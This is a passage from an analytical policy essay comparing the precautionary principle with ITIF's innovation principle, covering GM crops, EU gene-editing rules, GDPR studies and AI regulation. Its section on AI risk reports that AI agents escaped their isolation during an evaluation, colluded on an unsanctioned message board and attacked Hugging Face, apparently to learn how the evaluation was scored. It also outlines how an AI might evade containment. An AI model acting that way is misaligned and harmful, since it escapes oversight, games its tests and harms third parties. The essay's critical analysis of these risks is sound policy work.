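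The model makes delay look better than it should in one respect, because it assumes that a single period of waiting settles the question. Many African governments waited much longer without learning much. Purnhagen and Wesseler conclude that the known risks of GM corn, sugar beet and bananas were far too low to justify postponement, and that immediate introduction "aligns with the precautionary principle". If they are right, the governments that delayed these crops misapplied the Rio form of precaution and could have avoided the losses by following it properly.

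### Europe changes its rules for gene-edited plants

The EU has since relaxed its position on newer techniques such as gene editing, which alters a plant's own DNA at a chosen point and need not add genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court put edited plants under the GM rules, but on 17 June 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the regulation as the end of a long and complex revision.

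The regulation creates two categories of plants. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and officials treat these like any other plants once they have verified this. Plants with more extensive changes fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, the rules apply two years after they enter into force, in July 2028 at the earliest. In late 2026 the old regime still covers every gene-edited plant.

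Lawmakers had evidently concluded that the old default was too strict for plants that could also have been produced by conventional breeding. But at the European Parliament's request, they kept plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides out of category 1. Most of the GM crops in the studies above have one or both of those traits. The reform also doesn't loosen the rules for older GM varieties.

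### Does precaution explain Europe's lag in technology?

Atkinson argued in 2016 that precaution explains why the EU has fallen behind the leaders in innovation. He wrote that by the time a European company has worked through the regulations, competitors elsewhere have built up "unassailable head starts". In 2019, ITIF drew a contrast with the United States, writing that Washington regulated the early internet lightly and that a successful digital economy followed.

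Causes other than precaution could explain the evidence in both arguments. Atkinson cited a finding by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that Europe and the United States innovate at similar rates but that America moves money and workers to promising start-ups faster. Slow-moving capital explains that difference at least as well as precaution does. Public money also contributed to American success online, and ITIF itself lists the internet among the things defence agencies have funded. Its European counterexample, the restriction of Uber out of concern for local taxi firms, is protectionism rather than precaution.

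The legal scholar Anu Bradford makes the fullest case for other causes in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She argues that European start-ups face a market divided by language and national law, have less venture capital, and operate under bankruptcy rules that punish failure. Europe has also been worse at attracting skilled immigrants. Several of these obstacles are created by law, so Bradford's account is compatible with the view that Europe has many bad rules, but it conflicts with Atkinson's claim that precaution is "at the core" of the problem.

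We cannot tell from timing which of them is right. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, long after Google and Amazon had become dominant, but a European directive had regulated personal data since 1995. A better test is what changed after the GDPR took effect.

### Investment and advertising after the GDPR

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman ran such a test in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), which ITIF cites. They compared venture deals in the EU with deals in the United States before and after the law took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of EU deals each week fell by about 18 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell by about 40 percent. The comparison covers only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. If some of them moved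 money from Europe to the United States, the comparison also counts that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain.

Later studies found costs as well. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the launch of new ones. In an April 2026 article for the Brookings Institution, *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study of 61 countries in which companies heavily exposed to the EU market lost an average of 8 percent of their profits and 2 percent of their sales. The declines were larger for small technology firms and not significant for large IT providers. But they also report stronger demand for privacy technology and, for some privacy rules, small gains in consumer trust.

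ITIF also wrote that the GDPR cut the market share of small online advertising firms by 30 percent. The figure matches research by Cliqz and Ghostery, two makers of privacy software, and ITIF's endnote cites Cliqz's account of it. The two companies studied trackers, the code that advertisers place on other companies' websites to follow visitors. WARC, a marketing research service, reports that small advertising trackers lost 18 to 31 percent of their reach in Europe from April to July 2018, while Facebook's lost 7 percent and Google's gained 1 percent.

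Reach is the share of page loads on which a tracker appears. Ghostery's *GDPR* used it as a "proxy for market share" and concluded only that the law "may have had" regressive effects on competition. ITIF took a figure from near the top of a range, presented reach as market share and dropped the "may". Advertisers pay different prices for different pages, so a firm can lose a third of its reach without losing a third of its revenue. Some of the decline was also intended, since the law requires a legal basis, often the user's consent, for tracking people.

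The underlying finding still holds after these corrections, because the biggest companies kept their position while small ones shrank. Ghostery suggested that website owners had dropped smaller advertisers whose compliance was harder to verify. This is a real drawback of regulation, and an awkward one for a law meant partly to restrain large platforms.

It is less clear how much this evidence shows about precaution. The GDPR protects a legal right to control personal data, and lawmakers could justify it without appealing to an uncertain future harm. Its costs show that compliance can be expensive, but complying with a rule adopted after proven harm could be expensive too.

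Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen consider the evidence on how regulation affects innovation mixed overall, but they find much more consistent evidence that regulatory uncertainty harms it. When companies cannot tell what the rules will be, they postpone irreversible investments. In the United States, the first medical device of a new kind spends about a third longer in the approval process than the devices that follow it, and the delay shrinks when regulators publish objective guidance.

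This finding counts against the EU where its laws are vague. It is also a problem for the innovation principle, which calls for case-by-case regulation and does not define the "reasonable expectation" that other remedies will not suffice. A company planning a product five years ahead might prefer a strict rule it can read today to a lenient one that a regulator may tighten later. ITIF could answer that sector regulators can publish clear standards in advance, as it wants them to do for self-driving cars.

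### Which cases get counted

Most of ITIF's shorter historical examples are warnings that look foolish now. A New Jersey town banned pedestrians from wearing a Sony Walkman while crossing the street in 1982, and campaigners warned in 2005 that radio chips would turn American passports into "terrorist beacons". ITIF says most people understand in hindsight that "bans only held back progress".

Some of these alarms had some basis. ITIF lists early calls to ban cars, which turned out to be deadly, though few people would give them up. It also describes how Google responded to complaints about Street View, its street-level photo service, by blurring number plates and lowering its cameras. When a company adds safeguards because of a warning, the lack of later harm does not show that the warning was wrong.

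The EU's European Environment Agency collected cases of the opposite kind in *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013). A British factory inspector described the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, and the EU's full ban took effect in 2005. The agency cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link to one cancer was plausible but unproven, instead of 1993 would have meant about 34,000 fewer victims in the Netherlands. Other chapters cover lead in petrol and PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals. The Dutch figure is a modelled loss, like the African ones, but it concerns a disease that doctors had diagnosed.

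| | Proved harmful | Proved harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted early | Thalidomide in the United States | GM crops in Kenya |
| Allowed | Asbestos | Most consumer products |

ITIF takes its cases from the top right of this table, and the agency takes its cases from the bottom left. Neither collection can show how often precaution goes wrong, because each group picked its cases after learning how they ended. Successful precaution also leaves little to write about, because the harm doesn't happen. For example, American regulators withheld approval from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects elsewhere, and most of the children it would have harmed in the United States were born healthy.

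In the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms and found that only four were: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and the corn disease southern leaf blight. In the rest, the risk was real, the science was still unsettled, no regulator had acted, or the case did not fit for some other reason.

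Their result shows that critics had been careless with examples. The 88 cases were accusations collected from the critics' writings, not a sample of regulations, so the result does not mean that precaution is wrong only four times in 88. The method also sorts cases by whether the hazard was real, without weighing the benefits that people lost. A ban on a product with a small real risk and an enormous benefit would not count as a false alarm, yet it could be a worse mistake than all four false alarms they found.

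To get a fair sample, researchers would list every technology that drew a credible warning in a given period, whether or not governments restricted it, before looking up what happened next. They would record what the law did while the evidence was inconclusive and why, so that a ban meant to protect taxi drivers or export markets did not count as precaution. For each technology they would then estimate both the harm done and the benefits forgone, since the harm from one product like asbestos could outweigh the benefits lost by restricting many products like the Walkman. They would also have to follow each case for decades, because asbestos cancers can appear 40 years after exposure.

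## Applying the principle to AI

The examples of GM crops and portable stereos can support a presumption in favour of AI only if AI poses similar risks. In 2019, most of the AI rules under discussion did concern fairly ordinary products, such as delivery robots and face-matching software. ITIF called eleven policies, some in force and some proposed, unwise applications of the precautionary principle.

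### Eleven policies

Four of the policies are bans, three require prior approval, and four impose restrictions that ITIF considers unnecessary.

| How the policy treats AI | ITIF's examples |
|---|---|
| Too dangerous to allow | Bans on lethal autonomous weapons, government facial recognition, autonomous vehicles and delivery robots |
| Too dangerous unless proven safe | A federal algorithm safety board, permits to phase in autonomous trucks, special waivers for drone flights |
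| Too dangerous without strict rules | Consent for biometric data, limits on testing autonomous vehicles, explainable algorithms, human review |

San Francisco temporarily banned delivery robots from most of its sidewalks in 2017. Norman Yee, the city supervisor who had proposed a complete ban, said sidewalks "should be prioritized for humans". The city later switched to permits, which cost more than $1,400 for one robot and last 180 days, with an extension of up to 180 more. ITIF prefers the approach of Virginia, Idaho and Ohio, which allow the robots, and notes that the last leg of a delivery can make up 28 percent of a product's transport cost. ITIF's complaint about the fees is fair. But Yee's objection was about who gets sidewalk space, which has little to do with scientific uncertainty, and a short permit is similar to the pilot programmes that ITIF recommends.

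Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed the algorithm safety board to audit, monitor and license "major" algorithms. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed an agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until trials proved them safe and effective. ITIF replies that existing agencies can do this work, as the Food and Drug Administration does when it reviews software that looks for diabetic eye disease. It adds that nobody has settled which algorithms count as major, and that software that keeps learning might need approval repeatedly. These are good objections to licensing software that recommends films, but they are weaker for a general-purpose model, which one company can sell to hospitals, banks and programmers, because no existing agency is responsible for the whole model.

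Under the GDPR, people can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an algorithm makes a decision with serious consequences for them. Article 22 also gives them a right not to be subject to such a decision if no human took part. ITIF argues that the most accurate systems are often the hardest to explain. Its example is Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital trained on the records of 700,000 patients. It predicts schizophrenia extremely well, but its developers cannot easily tell why it flags a particular person. ITIF also points out that a bank need not explain its full reasoning when a human employee refuses a loan.

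The argument works better for diagnosis, where doctors can check predictions against what happens to the patient, than for loans. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. ITIF wants companies to correct any wrong refusals, and companies are more likely to find them if applicants can see the reasons for a decision and ask a person to review it.

ITIF predicts ten harmful effects from policies like these: slower and more expensive development, less innovation, lower-quality AI, less adoption, slower growth, fewer options for consumers, higher prices, worse service, fewer social benefits, and a weaker position in trade and national security. These effects overlap, so they should not be added together. For example, a shop that doesn't adopt a useful system will also have higher prices.

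Several of the proposals ITIF criticizes were driven by fear that the technology would work and displace workers, not by uncertainty about its dangers. A taxi industry group asked New York to ban self-driving cars for 50 years, and Chicago lawmakers proposed a ban because they considered the cars a "job killer". The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, suggested permits to slow the arrival of autonomous trucks and raise money for displaced drivers. ITIF distinguishes safety rules from job protection at one point, but it still classifies the job-protection measures as precautionary, which makes precaution look more common and less reasonable than it was.

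### Five recommendations and a thumbprint

In place of these policies, ITIF recommends algorithmic accountability, pilot programmes, help for displaced workers, the same performance standards for AI as for humans, and separate rules for each sector. The demand for equal standards is useful. When the advocacy group Access Now warned that a border system with 99.9 percent accuracy would misidentify 76,000 of the 76 million people who arrive in the United States each year, ITIF asked how many people human officers misidentify. That is the right comparison, but ITIF does not give a figure for human officers.

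The innovation principle would apply to AI mainly through algorithmic accountability. A regulator would ask whether the operator (whoever deploys the algorithm) injured consumers, had adequate controls and corrected the harm. Penalties would rise with negligence and with the severity of the injury. Developers would not be liable for what operators do with their algorithms.

ITIF applies this to the case of an Illinois mother who sued the amusement park company Six Flags for scanning her son's thumbprint for a season pass. State law requires written consent for such scans. ITIF argues that the scan caused no actual harm, so there should be "little, if any penalty". The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people can sue under this law without showing actual harm, and damages run from $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. A park that scanned 10,000 visitors could therefore owe between $10 million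 and $50 million. The law also led Google to block an app in Illinois that matched users' faces to paintings.

But the boy cannot change his thumbprint. If thieves copy it from a database in ten years, he may never learn where they got it, and then he has nobody to sue. Penalizing companies only after an injury also treats a careless park the same as a careful one until something goes wrong, although ITIF itself wants regulators to look at a company's controls. Health inspectors fine restaurants for dirty kitchens before any customer falls ill. A smaller fine for collecting prints without consent would address disproportionate damages without waiting for a leak.

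### Are AI's risks modest and reversible?

ITIF's presumption depends on most innovations having risks that are "modest and not irreversible". In 2019 ITIF dismissed Elon Musk's warnings that AI threatened civilisation as "nonsense".

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation was scored. According to Fortune (2026), several outside experts think the episode may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which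 the company has pledged to pause development. OpenAI has not confirmed this. It said the pre-release model involved was an internal research prototype, which it had since deactivated and encrypted.

The break-in is strong evidence that current safeguards can fail and that the victim may be a company that never agreed to take part. It is much weaker evidence about irreversible harm, because OpenAI could still switch the model off.

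The warnings from Anthropic in September 2026 concern future systems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned and wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend (alignment), agreed. Fortune (2026) quoted him putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent and saying that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

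Castro answered a week later in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. He argued that the 10 percent figure has no empirical basis, because there are no past cases to count and no model that converts today's capabilities into a probability of extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also says that no scientific method exists for determining the odds. The estimate is therefore a personal judgement, although it comes from someone who works on the problem. But a lack of data does not make a probability small, and ITIF had no better data when it called Musk "completely wrong".

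Castro also compares the warnings to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole. Physicists could test that fear because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without creating one, but there is no comparable natural evidence that could show AI to be safe.

Castro's better argument is that extinction requires a long chain of events. An AI system must become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, gain autonomy and resources, evade detection or containment, and overcome any remaining obstacles. If each of these five steps has a 25 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about one in 1,000. If each has a 63 percent chance, it is about 10 percent. Multiplying can mislead, however, because a system that had become vastly more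 capable would probably find the later steps easier. Castro writes that researchers have demonstrated parts of the chain "in controlled settings", but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already escaped from a controlled setting.

By Kaivanto's threshold, a regulator with no further evidence should restrict a technology with a 10 percent chance of causing harm if wrongly permitting it would be more than nine times as bad as wrongly restricting it. At a one in 1,000 chance, the ratio rises to 999. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation, and argues that a society that stopped AI development would be likely to restart it. If she is right, wrongly permitting AI that causes extinction would be far more than 999 times as bad as wrongly restricting AI. Castro's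 position holds only if the probability of harm is much lower or delay is much more harmful.

The two readings of ITIF's principle give different answers about the risk of human extinction from AI. A government that waits to fix problems "if they occur" cannot fix extinction. The definition lets it act earlier if it reasonably expects other remedies to fail. No court can compensate people for extinction, so the dispute is about whether it is reasonable to expect the harm. ITIF's exception for nuclear power suggests that a fairly low probability could be enough to justify acting early.

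Kaivanto's method does not settle the matter, because it requires an estimate of how bad each mistake would be. An official could list the consequences for software that reads eye scans. No such list can be complete for general-purpose models, which write code, give medical advice and operate other software, because their users keep finding new applications. This uncertainty also weakens ITIF's presumption, since past innovations are a poor guide to the average risk of a product whose uses nobody can list.

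### A legal duty to act before proof

The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so uncertainty about an irreversible harm does not excuse delay. They combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability of extinction and say only that it is generally thought to be above zero.

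That last step needs more support. Almost any activity carries some chance of disaster, so no state could meet a duty triggered by every risk above zero. The argument needs a minimum level of evidence before the duty applies. The legal status of the precautionary principle is also disputed. Even if states do have the duty, it does not require a ban. A government might meet it through compulsory testing, which costs far less.

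ITIF has answered arguments of this kind in two ways. *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023) replied to a public statement that ranked AI extinction risk with nuclear war, objecting that AI is not primarily a military technology and that business competition will shape its effects. This is a good reason not to copy nuclear arms control, but commercial products can be dangerous too. Castro was more careful in 2026, writing that potentially catastrophic risks "justify research precisely because uncertainty remains". He and the lawyers therefore agree that uncertainty is a reason to act, but disagree about whether that includes slowing development.

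### From ten principles to "sensible safeguards"

In ITIF's *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023), Castro expanded the 2019 recommendations into a checklist. Three items carry over almost directly: regulators should not favour humans over AI, should judge how a system performs rather than how a company built it, and should write rules for each sector rather than for the technology. A fourth is to avoid "AI myopia", or too narrow a focus on AI. The other six are about drafting and enforcement. Regulators should define AI precisely, use existing laws, check that a rule's benefits outweigh its costs, make it as efficient as possible, apply it to all companies alike and consult experts.

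Most of these recommendations would improve any regulation, but judging performance instead of process is harder to apply to rare disasters. A regulator can measure how often a lending algorithm makes mistakes. It can't wait for several catastrophes to measure how well a model avoids them, so it has to look at tests, security and other parts of the process.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, conflicts with the call for sector rules because it regulates AI as a technology across the economy. It sets obligations according to risk and bans some uses. The European Commission said in 2018 that it would apply the EU's innovation principle to new AI rules, which shows how little that principle has in common with ITIF's. Druzin and colleagues criticise the Act from the opposite side, writing that it requires a way to shut systems down safely but does not directly address the risk of extinction.

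ITIF wants Congress to override state laws written specifically for AI. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) argued in March that companies cannot compete under "fifty different legal regimes" and called for a light-touch national framework that leaves states free to enforce laws that apply to everyone. One national rule would certainly be cheaper to follow, but it would also keep states from trying out different AI rules on a small scale, though ITIF praises small-scale trials of AI itself.

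Castro's tone on safety has changed since 2019, but he still opposes precautionary regulation by default. In December 2025 he opposed a ban on superintelligence and proposed incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead. ITIF (2025) described AI systems at the time as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats", a description that looked much weaker after the break-in seven months later. In May 2026 he called the cyber threat from AI real but said the only solution was for companies to defend themselves with AI (ITIF, 2026).

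By September Castro had also conceded that agents find ways around restrictions and that AI helps people commit fraud and cyberattacks. He asked for serious investment in testing, containment, monitoring and alignment research. In October he argued that antitrust law should let rival companies develop safety standards together, according to the summary on ITIF's *Daniel Castro* page. In November he urged Congress, in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, to combine "sensible safeguards" with more federal money for safety research and support for the government's centre for AI standards. He also wanted data centre operators to pay their fair share of electricity costs.

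Castro's main worry is still that governments will do too little to promote AI. In *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?*, he proposed a national strategy to pick ten sectors, set adoption targets for each and have Congress measure progress every year. The article also opposes pausing research and "holding back releases of new frontier models".

These positions are hard to combine. A safety test is useful mainly because a bad result can change what happens next. If a model fails a containment test and the company releases it anyway, the test protects no one. Castro may object to holding back models in general but not to delaying one that has failed a test. If so, he accepts a form of ex ante regulation for the most capable systems, and the remaining questions are who sets the test and whether companies can ignore it.

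In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for a broader slowdown, arguing that capabilities should advance slowly enough for "risk prevention" to keep up. Castro replies that more capable AI would give safety researchers better tools. Both could be right, since the tools help only if researchers have time to use them before the next generation of models arrives. On this question, Castro is disagreeing with one of ITIF's donors, Anthropic.

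### The superintelligence bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development. Castro responded for ITIF that the benefits of AI are "already tangible" while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". ITIF (2026) also warned that China would continue development and gain a decisive lead, and that the underlying risks would remain.

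Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman went further in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They object to prison sentences of up to 20 years, a pause with no fixed end and a new cabinet department to control the technology. Castro focuses mainly on the benefits Americans would lose, whereas Thierer and Thielman are at least as concerned about government power over technology and speech. They also argue that the bill contradicts Sanders's earlier plan to fund public programmes from AI profits, but the two are largely compatible, since a government can restrict an industry's most dangerous products and tax the rest.

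The objection about China is more serious, because a pause in one country may only change who builds the dangerous system. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, answers that giving up safety oversight to win a race does not make a country secure, and that AI's security problems call for stronger regulation. A leading country could still lose control of its own systems. Thierer and Thielman themselves report that the bill also directs the government to seek international safety agreements. Pausing after an agreement would be safer than pausing before one, but a country that rules out a pause in advance has little to offer in the negotiation.

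### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over 80 incidents in which the company allegedly lost control of its AI systems, including the attack on Hugging Face (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

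The case suits ex post remedies unusually well because the agents that broke in were OpenAI's, the victim is known, and OpenAI has the money to pay. It would also meet ITIF's test for accountability, since OpenAI was both developer and operator, its controls failed, and an outside company was harmed. Accountability would be less clear if another company had deployed OpenAI's model, because ITIF would then hold that company responsible, even if only OpenAI could have found the fault.

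Even here the remedy is slow. The state sued four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years. If California's count is correct, the general threat of liability did not prevent a long series of incidents, though companies had little idea how courts would treat them. A win for the state would make that threat more credible.

Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs an experiment with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected payout is at most $1 billion. It bears one percent of the risk it creates, and would rationally refuse to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap for moderate disasters, but no insurer could cover $100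 trillion in damage.

California is also considering rules that would apply before an injury occurs. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that the state has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. In Congress, the revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor for AI rules, which normally leaves states free to go further. ITIF's preferred national framework would still let California sue AI companies under its general laws, but would probably block a shutdown power written specifically for AI.
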